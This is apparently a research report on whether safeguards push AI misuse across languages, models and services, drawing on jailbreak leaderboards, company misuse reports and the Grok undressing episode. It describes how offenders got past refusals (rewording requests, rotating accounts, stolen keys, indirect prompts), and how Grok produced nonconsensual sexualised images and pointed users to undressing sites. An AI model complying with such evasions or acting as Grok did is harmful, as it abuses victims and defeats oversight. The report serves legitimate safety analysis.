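Poor language skills can also make a model look less safe. In some harmless tasks in the agent test, an agent failed if it couldn't use the tools properly, even if it did nothing dangerous. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and technical failures separately avoids both errors. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) instead gives the model a fixed choice of answers and measures which one the model assigns a higher probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This shows a preference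 between the answers, but not whether the model could give an offender useful instructions.

### When the judge doesn't know the language

Reading thousands of answers in many languages is expensive, so researchers often have another AI model judge them. In the first joint test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. The most common reason was that the judge accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

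In the Japanese results, the judge marked 41 of one model's 400 answers as unacceptable. Human reviewers marked 81, including all of those 41. Relying on the judge alone would have halved the apparent failure rate, from 20 to 10 per cent. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often.

In the agent test, two automatic judges disagreed with people on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although both were too strict in Mandarin. If a judge is more lenient in Telugu than in English, the safety gap between the two languages looks smaller than it is.

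### Do offenders switch languages?

Translation software makes it easy to try another language, but the model's help may be less useful in that language. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on ordinary tasks in ten languages other than English. The agents did worse than in English, and the researchers attribute 55 per cent of the gap to the models themselves.

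As an invented example, suppose a harmful request succeeds 10 per cent of the time in English and 15 per cent of the time in another language. If the answer in that language is a third less useful, the offender gains nothing by switching. Marx and Dunaiski also found that other ways of getting past safeguards generally worked about as well in English as in the African languages, or better. An offender who already knows English would have little reason to change languages.

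The companies' misuse reports describe offenders who use many languages, mostly to suit their audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propagandists who used the company's model, Claude, to produce material in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. It also describes an operator in Bangladesh who wrote fake news in Bengali for rural Bangladeshis. If Claude's safeguards were weaker in Bengali, that may have made the work easier, but it would not show that the weakness drew the operator to Bengali, since the operator had an obvious reason to use it anyway.

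These offenders worked around safeguards that blocked them. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection. Another operator, running a campaign aimed at Malaysian voters, negotiated milder wording after Claude refused some requests.

The users in OpenAI's June 2026 report wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and OpenAI mentions no attempt to get around the refusal by asking in another language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports switching between AI models, but not between languages.

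None of these cases shows an offender choosing a language because its safeguards were weaker, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and someone who briefly tried another language might not seem worth a case study. Companies may also overlook misuse in the languages where their safeguards are weakest, if their monitoring has the same gaps as the guard models.

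OpenAI (2025) listed the use of Chinese among the signs that a group of accounts was serving the needs of Chinese intelligence. A company could look for displacement by checking how often users repeat a refused request in another language. It would need to compare these users with similar users who had not been refused, because many bilingual people switch languages anyway. A rise in such switching after the company tightened its English safeguards would be stronger evidence.

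### The risk to ordinary speakers

Weak safeguards can also harm people who are not trying to get past them. Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource ones to produce harmful content, even when users had no harmful intent. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave Hausa speakers answers that described toxic local products as safe for people. The speakers had not switched to Hausa to get those answers, and weakening the English safeguards would not have improved them.

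People who mix languages may face a similar risk, because safeguards tend to be less reliable when one message contains several languages. Mixing languages is normal in much of Africa, so a developer that treated every mixed message as suspicious would penalise these speakers as well as failing to protect them.

The communities with the weakest protection also have few ways to measure it. African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions, and the joint government tests only partly make up for this. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the institutes that led the joint tests also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote new fraud tasks for the agent test. Four institutes outside the lead group contributed substantially to that test's design, and Kenya's was the only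 one of the four that did not run any models. As with Facebook's moderation, speakers of these languages depend on how much organisations elsewhere choose to invest in them.

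## AI services: unequal safeguards, and what refused or banned users did next

When one AI model refuses a request, the user can try another within minutes, and some leading models are far easier to misuse than others. Misuse should therefore move easily between models, but the published cases are mixed. One Chinese influence operation apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Other attackers reworded their requests, or stole access to a strong model even though weaker ones were freely available. AI companies see little of what users do elsewhere after a refusal, and even less after a ban, so nobody has been able to calculate how often misuse moves to another model.

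### How much safeguards differ

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on four leading hosted models. The attacks were 1,000 random combinations of mostly public methods and 500 combinations that experts had put together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how many were "universal jailbreaks", meaning that they defeated the safeguards for more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one risk area. The areas were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons.

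| Model | Successes in 1,000 random attacks | Successes in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a lower limit because the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either model. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about three in 1,000. The researchers also did not test adaptive attacks, which adjust to a particular model's responses and can be more powerful.

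The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. Expertise raised the success rate from 6 to 77 per cent on Grok and from 2 to 46 per cent on Gemini. Once someone finds an attack that works, others can reuse it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

How much the gap matters depends on the attacker. A cost of $14,000 would put off most people acting alone, but one criminal group in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report hoped to make at least $1.5 million from a single victim's data. For a group like that, the risk of losing its accounts or attracting an investigation may matter more than the $14,000.

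The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy for Congress, found less difference between services. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO's covert testers got past the safeguards of all four services in spring 2026. It took them under 12 hours to get each service to produce a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid.

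These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. GAO needed one usable plan from each service, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that would work on most requests. Someone planning a single act of violence also needs only one plan, so for that person the services' safeguards may differ less than FAR.AI's costs suggest.

### Newer models

Later tests still show differences between models' safeguards. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The table uses results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for models reported on in November 2026. The last column is a calculation that assumes each attempt has the same independent chance of success.

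| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance of success, chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 |

This gap is much smaller than the hundredfold difference in FAR.AI's costs, but the two tests measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that safeguards have become more equal. The gap is also wider in Gray Swan's public contests, where the share of attempts that succeeded in late November ranged from 0.3 per cent on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, among 24 models.

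On a monitored service, every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and ban the user. Monitoring therefore adds to the value of a modest difference in refusals, such as a user needing 50 attempts instead of 12.

Safeguards can change after a model's release, so these rankings may not last. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, repeatedly tested models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most results barely changed, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of harmless biology questions to 57 per cent. Before that change, a legitimate biologist had good reason to try a competitor. A company that loses biology users after tightening its safeguards therefore can't assume they meant harm.

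### Help with terrorism

In a pilot benchmark published in July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help to someone preparing an attack. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases, and in another 15 per cent they warned about the danger but still gave the information.

Each test asked one question, with no follow-up or attempt to get around a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have obtained more. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but helped with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. Changing only the stated reason for a request raised the share that models fulfilled from 17 to 42 per cent, so a refused user may gain as much by changing the request as by switching to another model.

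Hosted models were not always safer than open-weight ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, had the best results, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. But an open-weight model's good default behaviour protects only against people who use it as released. The benchmark included two models whose safety training somebody had removed, and they fulfilled 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

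### Open-weight models: a few months behind

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) accounts for this difference in its safety index, which scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index tests hosted models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same.

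An attacker who uses an open-weight model may have to accept weaker abilities. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured this gap for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese models with earlier hosted ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

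AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The short tasks are stronger evidence than the simulated networks, because AISI had fewer networks to compare. The networks also had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company.

Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers repeated the request until it complied. FAR.AI had similar results in May. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attacks on the model's safeguards succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested. One public attack on DeepSeek's previous model also worked on this one without changes.

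If the recent pattern holds, a user refused by a leading hosted model can thus expect an open-weight model of similar ability within months, but the pattern may not hold. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. In a later joint test by the British and American government institutes, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* nevertheless describes the results as consistent with the four-to-seven-month estimate.

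Price is another reason to switch. At advertised prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who moves from Claude to DeepSeek might be avoiding safeguards or just saving money, and only avoiding safeguards counts as displacement. The largest open-weight models also need far more computing power than most people have at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), so most attackers would have to run it on someone else's servers, and the owner could in principle monitor what they do.

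### What an attacker gives up by switching

Whether a refused user gains by switching to another model depends on how hard the task is. In this invented example, the chance of success is the chance that a model agrees to help multiplied by the chance that its help is good enough.

| Model | Chance it helps | Propaganda post: help is good enough | Overall | Network intrusion: help is good enough | Overall |
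|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, well protected | 10% | 100% | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Strong, poorly protected | 80% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Open-weight | 100% | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

A propagandist does best with the open-weight model, because writing a post doesn't require a more capable one. Someone trying to break into a network does best with the strong but poorly protected model. If its developer improved its safeguards to match the best, the intruder's chance of success would fall from 40 to 6 per cent, but the propagandist would be almost unaffected. Better safeguards on the least protected leading services should therefore reduce difficult kinds of misuse most, which supports a minimum standard like the one FAR.AI proposes.

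That assumes a developer can protect a model well without making it much less capable. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), from F5, a company that sells security products, suggests this is possible. In August, F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 top for both ability and security, and put Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its leaderboard. So an attacker may have to choose between ability and weak safeguards, even though a developer doesn't have to give up ability to make a model secure.

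Text quality also seems to matter little in propaganda. The Russian-linked operation Fish Food used ChatGPT to write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that the accounts' follower counts probably explain the difference. If so, an influence operation loses little by using a weaker model.

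### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

One influence operation went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. In October 2025, Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. In the middle of that month, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit her. OpenAI linked the account to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement.

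The user already had a plan with six themes:

- posting hostile comments about Takaichi and making them more visible
- attacking her position on immigration, including through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents
- using fake accounts and real internet users to complain about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right views
- turning anger over American tariffs into a distraction from relations with China
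- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a while. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign's progress. The campaign had evidently gone ahead with every theme except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags.

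OpenAI found one of the hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, often on newly created accounts. In November, some accounts used a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. These accounts also criticised Takaichi in English for suggesting that Japan might give military help if China attacked Taiwan. OpenAI found no sign that the posts came from its models.

Almost nobody saw the posts OpenAI found. No YouTube video had more than four views, the most popular image on Pixiv had 108, and the tweets typically got no response. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, because platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, according to the user's own report.

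This is unusually good evidence that a refused plan went ahead, because the same user described it before and after. It's less clear that the refusal displaced much harm. The user had already worked out the main themes before asking ChatGPT, and the organisation had plenty of other resources. According to its reports, it had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, used more than 100 tactics, and ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers.

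OpenAI doesn't establish that the operators used DeepSeek or Qwen to finish this plan. They may have finished it without AI or asked several models at once. In either case, the refusal denied them one source of advice but didn't stop the campaign. The operators had their own models, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards drove them away, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China and a police organisation would have reasons to keep its work on its own computers.

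The refusal probably doesn't explain the tiny audience either. Most of the accounts were new and had few followers, and platforms were quickly removing others. A better plan from ChatGPT would not have solved those problems.

After the refusal, the user kept using ChatGPT to edit reports. Extremist groups divide their activity similarly when they keep milder posts on large platforms and put violent ones elsewhere. In this case, the user's return helped the defender, because OpenAI learned only then what had happened.

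### Using several models

Some attackers use several models from the start. OpenAI noted this in its October 2025 misuse report, and wrote in its February 2026 report that attackers may use different models for different parts of their work. In No Bell, the pro-Russian operation aimed at Africa, a user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The user also asked ChatGPT to alter a picture that Gemini seemed to have made, which then appeared on a Facebook page about Kenya.

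Nothing suggests that a refusal led the No Bell user to Gemini. People with harmless aims also combine models, because one may be better at images and another at text. The organisation behind the terrorism benchmark has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI for practical help, involving at least 11 tools. These records show that misuse is spread across many tools, but not whether anyone chose one because another had refused.

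Still, attackers who already use several services can switch more easily. They have accounts on the other services and know what each model does well, so after a refusal they only have to paste the request into another window. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a refused attacker is unlikely to give up and will probably try several models. This is plausible, but FAR.AI tested models, not the behaviour of refused users. Fewer than half of the burglars interviewed in the 1980s said they would look for another target, although they would have had to go much further to find one.

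Some users who are refused stay with the same model and change their requests. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who ran a propaganda operation through a local radio station. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude also pointed out that a system for scoring journalists rewarded political loyalty, and the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

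### Stealing access to a strong model

Attackers seem to care about more than weak safeguards. Several attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used stolen API keys to access Claude, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free. An API key is a code that lets software use a model and bills the key's owner.

| Who | What they did | Did they want a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|
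| A French-speaking hacktivist | Spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen keys | Possibly, but the keys were also free and hid the hacktivist's identity |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Stole keys from their victims, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations | Possibly, for the same reasons |
| A Russian-speaking criminal group | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, looking for access to an unreleased Claude model | Yes, this was its stated aim |
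| Customers of a fake reseller | Signed up for cheap access to Claude but received another model | They wanted Claude, but may have had no harmful purpose |

The Russian-speaking group is the best evidence that attackers care how capable a model is. The group, which had earlier stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies, tried more than a dozen ways to get the unreleased model, and all of them failed. An attacker who only wanted to avoid refusals wouldn't have tried so hard to get it.

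The hacktivist's results show why an attacker would want a capable model. Working alone, the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and took records that included those of party donors and members. The hacktivist relied on Claude's abilities but also compared findings from several AI models.

Google has also found that some AI tools sold on underground markets are commercial models resold under other names. This too suggests that criminals want what the commercial models can do. But buyers can't always tell which model they are using, as the case of the fake Claude reseller shows. That reseller also stole its customers' login details and sold them to other resellers, who supplied them for malicious use.

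An attacker with a stolen API key can avoid bans and bills, but the model can still refuse requests. Some attackers have therefore tried to reach restricted models through model-testing companies and programmes that give trusted users special access, where safeguards may be lighter. Anthropic says that the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems, and that none of the attackers broke into its own systems.

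Because access is tied to an account, a developer also depends on its customers to protect their keys. Anthropic can ban the hacktivist, but the same person looks like a legitimate customer when using the next stolen key. The key's owner may have to pay for the attack and may be suspected of it.

### The most protected models are missing from the cases

Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and cover seven kinds of misuse. All but one involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was a case of distillation (training a model on another model's answers), which involved Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest and most protected models.

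Attackers might have avoided these models because of their safeguards. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on them and that the safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, refusals on Fable may have kept some misuse on Anthropic's own less protected models, which would be displacement within one company.

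But the dates may explain much of the pattern. Mythos Preview appeared only in April 2026, more than four months into the period, and the hacktivist was active that spring. Attackers who had built their tools around Opus or Sonnet had little reason to rebuild them while those models still worked. The Russian-speaking group's search for an unreleased model also shows that some attackers wanted newer models but couldn't get them.

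Price could matter too. An attacker who runs many AI agents at once may choose the cheapest model that can do the job, as a legitimate business would. This argument is weaker for attackers who use stolen keys, because someone else pays. But a stolen key may not give access to every model, and heavy use of an expensive model might alert the key's owner sooner.

The absence might also reflect what Anthropic can detect. Safeguards that stop a request at once may leave no operation to describe, while a skilled attacker who got past them might go unnoticed. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, not a representative sample. For cyber operations, though, it says it found no malicious activity on these models at all.

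The distillation case suggests that attackers turn to the most protected models when they need the most capable ones, though we can't tell from one case how common this is. Someone copying a model's abilities wants the strongest model available, and many of the questions they need to ask look harmless, so safeguards against dangerous requests may not stop them.

Anthropic could investigate further by checking how many users refused by Fable sent the same request to Opus soon afterwards. As with switching between languages, it would need a comparison group of users who had not been refused. A count of misuse on each model, adjusted for usage and how long the model has been available, would also help, but the published cases include neither this count nor the comparison.

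### What a company cannot see after a ban

A developer that bans an account doesn't learn whether the person using it has stopped misusing AI. The person might have opened another account, bought a stolen API key, gone to a competitor or downloaded an open-weight model. The developer may recognise some returning users from their methods, but a person who changes methods or uses another customer's key is harder to identify.

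OpenAI could follow the Takaichi campaign because the user still had an account after the refusal. A ban in mid-October would have stopped the user from getting help with editing reports, but OpenAI might then never have learned that the campaign went ahead. A company that wants to measure displacement therefore has a reason to leave a suspicious account open for a while, but this also allows more misuse, a risk that would be hard to justify for a suspected bomb plot.

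Even before a ban, a developer sees only part of an influence operation. Anthropic can observe operators planning and writing, but once an operation is live, Anthropic relies on public sources, other companies and outside researchers to follow it. When people run an open-weight model privately, its developer sees none of their requests.

The companies that receive displaced users can more easily notice them. A sudden rise in harmful requests after a competitor tightened its safeguards would be a sign of displacement, especially if other services saw no similar rise. But users are most likely to move to services with weak safeguards, which may also monitor the least. Much of the published evidence on what attackers do comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models held up best in FAR.AI's tests, so it covers users who stayed or came back better than those who left for good.

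## AI undressing tools: Grok and the sites around it

Undressing tools use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexualised picture. Specialist websites had offered this for years. Around New Year 2026, users of X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would do something similar for free and post the result in public. Grok produced millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. Most of this misuse was probably new, because Grok had made it easy and there is no sign that a safeguard elsewhere had recently pushed people there. X's restrictions largely ended the misuse on X, but people could still make such images on Grok's own app and website. No published figures give the number of users who moved there or to specialist sites.

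### From the first requests to the restrictions

Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, launched its image-editing feature on X on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Users replied to photographs that women had posted and asked Grok to change or remove their clothes. Grok posted the altered picture in the same conversation, where the woman and her followers could see it.

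In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

On 8 and 9 January, X limited image features to paying users. TechSpot points out that this stopped only free users who asked Grok in a public reply. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, whoever asked. It also stopped users from generating new pictures of real people in such clothing, but only in countries where those pictures are illegal.

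*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports what the Associated Press found when it tried the tools the next morning.

| Way of using Grok | After 8–9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public reply on X | Paying users only | No edits showing real people in revealing clothing |
| Edit button on X | Open to free users | Editing still open to free users on 15 January |
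| Grok's app and website | Open to free users | Editing still open to free users on 15 January |

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the images, or 65 per cent, met this definition. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images that the Center believed Grok had made would be sexualised.

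The New York Times estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women, or 1.8 million in nine days. It analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, using one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand.

The two organisations started from almost the same total, so most of the difference comes from what they counted. The Center included men and children, and the Times aimed for a cautious minimum. The Center's sample of 20,000 was large enough that chance could shift its 65 per cent by less than one percentage point. Chance matters more for its estimate of over 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. Even if the Center classified every image correctly, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

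Neither estimate measures consent. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* notes that the Center did not examine users' requests and couldn't tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it. Some people were also editing pictures of themselves. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* observed that adult performers, who were using the trend to attract attention, made up a sizable part of the visible activity.

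### Why most of the misuse was probably new

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the images Grok's account posted in the 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. According to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, while five leading specialist sites averaged 79 an hour. Grok's output was about 17 times the five sites' combined output if 79 is the average for each site, or about 85 times if 79 is their total, as TechSpot reads it.

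If all those images had replaced images made on the five sites, the sites' output would have fallen by at least 94 per cent within days. There is no sign that it did. On these figures, nearly all the images on X were additional.

But the comparison leaves out most of the activity on specialist sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites for making sexualised images from photographs of real people. The ten busiest had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 75,000 an hour. If only one visit in 11 produced an image, those ten sites would have matched Grok's 6,700 images an hour. The 79 figure therefore probably covers only images that the sites displayed publicly.

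Oh's figure for Grok may also be too low. Oh found that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour, but the Times figures imply an average of 20,000 an hour. The gap between Grok and the specialist sites is good evidence that public undressing was mostly new, but much weaker evidence about how many such images people were making in private.

Grok's own growth is stronger evidence. It posted 1.8 million sexualised images in the nine days after Musk's picture, almost six times the number of images of any kind it had posted in the previous nine days. The increase followed a new feature and a celebrity's advertisement for it. Some customers of specialist sites may have tried Grok because it was free, but switching to a better offer would not be displacement.

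Other chatbots' refusals may have pushed some people to Grok, which also had weak safeguards in FAR.AI's weapons and cyber tests. However, those people could already have used a specialist site, and many of these sites offer one to five free images. Unlike the sites, Grok let people alter a woman's photograph without leaving the conversation, in front of everyone reading it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive.

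Many users were also copying one another. In *Grok'd*, CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, analysed 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording. This looks more like people joining a craze than determined offenders who would otherwise have found another tool.

### What happened after the restrictions

The share of Grok's images on X that were sexualized fell quickly. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53 per cent of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent, according to the group's follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

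X announced its ban on these edits late on 14 January, so the ban can't explain most of that fall. The earlier limit to paying users probably helped, and xAI may have added safeguards before announcing them. The craze may also have been fading on its own, as Indicator had predicted. Requests to Grok to change a woman's appearance also suggest this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts making such requests between November and 1 April, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. More than 33,000 still came in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped producing the images on X.

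We would expect a quick fall if an easy opportunity had induced the misuse. But some users may have continued in private, most obviously on Grok's app and website, which AI Forensics found produced far more explicit pictures than Grok's account on X. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that the group analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

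That is evidence that Grok's app was weakly protected, but it doesn't show that misuse moved there after X introduced restrictions. People were already using the app to make sexual images before then, and AI Forensics had no earlier count from the app for comparison. The analysis also doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people.

Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14 per cent in December to 17.8 per cent in January. Its share had grown by an average of about one percentage point a month over the previous year, so January's rise was unusually large. But the figure covers every use of Grok, and the controversy had given it enormous publicity. Monthly figures also can't show how many people came for the craze in the first week and how many came after the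 restrictions.

Later tests confirm that Grok remained a usable alternative. Nine Reuters reporters asked it to alter photographs, in some cases telling it that the person had not consented. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that it still sometimes complied. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests at first and 29 of 43 in a second round, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Protection also varied by victim. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a journalist for The Verge found Grok still readily undressed men.

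In June 2026, Wired found dozens of sexualised images and videos, including photorealistic ones of famous women, among public creations from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian, explains that users got past the limits by describing what they wanted indirectly. This is displacement of method, but it isn't clear how many of these users had come from X. The same article reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

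Even if many users moved to the app, the harm might not have moved in proportion. The app's images were more explicit, but the app doesn't post them under the victim's own photograph. If most of them stayed private, they may have done less harm than the ones posted publicly, though a private image can be shared later.

By May, SpaceX, which owns xAI, had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them over Grok. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that plaintiffs allege Grok made naked images of them from childhood photographs.

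### Visits to specialist sites

If the restrictions pushed many people to specialist sites, visits there should have risen after 8 January. The two main sources of traffic figures can't show whether they did.

| Source | Sites | Period | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Ten leading sites it tracks | October 2025 | Over 10 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | The ten busiest of its 181 sites | December 2025 to February 2026 | 161 million, or about 54 million a month |

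The fivefold difference between the figures may not reflect growth, because the two organisations chose different sites, and the Institute's list includes face-swapping and general image-editing tools that lack safeguards. The Institute's total also combines the weeks before, during and after the Grok episode. The 181 sites together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month from December to March, which shows how large the alternative to Grok was but not whether it had grown.

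The market was fairly stable before the episode, with visits to Indicator's ten sites only 4 per cent higher in October than six months earlier. But one leading site had more than doubled its earlier monthly average, so several others had probably lost visitors. A researcher who followed only that site after the restrictions on Grok could easily mistake ordinary competition for displacement.

Counting domains can mislead too, because one operator often runs several. The Institute looked closely at 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that shared the same icon, a sign of common ownership. Operators seem to keep spare domains in case they lose one. When a domain disappears, its visitors may move to another one run by the same operator.

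Grok did at least direct some X users to these sites. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes users who replied to revealing pictures, some made by Grok, and asked Grok which app was best for making such pictures. Grok named specialist services and linked to them. Patane couldn't determine whether these users wanted a new tool or were promoting one.

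X doesn't appear to have sent the undressing sites much of their traffic. It accounted for 1.3 million visits to the ten busiest sites from December to February, less than 1 per cent of their total. Some people may have seen a site's name on X and typed it in later, which would count as a direct visit. But many of the links on X had nothing to do with Grok's restrictions. A network of about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, had been advertising one service there since April 2025.

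Weekly visits to a fixed set of sites would be a better test, but publicity would complicate that too. The Institute found that posts of news coverage about fake intimate images rose from 3,307 in December to 18,510 in January. Some readers may have first learned of these tools from the coverage. If they then visited a specialist site, that would be induced misuse, but it would look like displacement in the traffic figures.

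Comparisons with later months have the opposite problem, because other measures may have reduced the traffic. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that in May the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 undressing sites that they had to let victims request the removal of images. By June, undressing apps no longer appeared in the Institute's searches of Apple's and Google's app stores.

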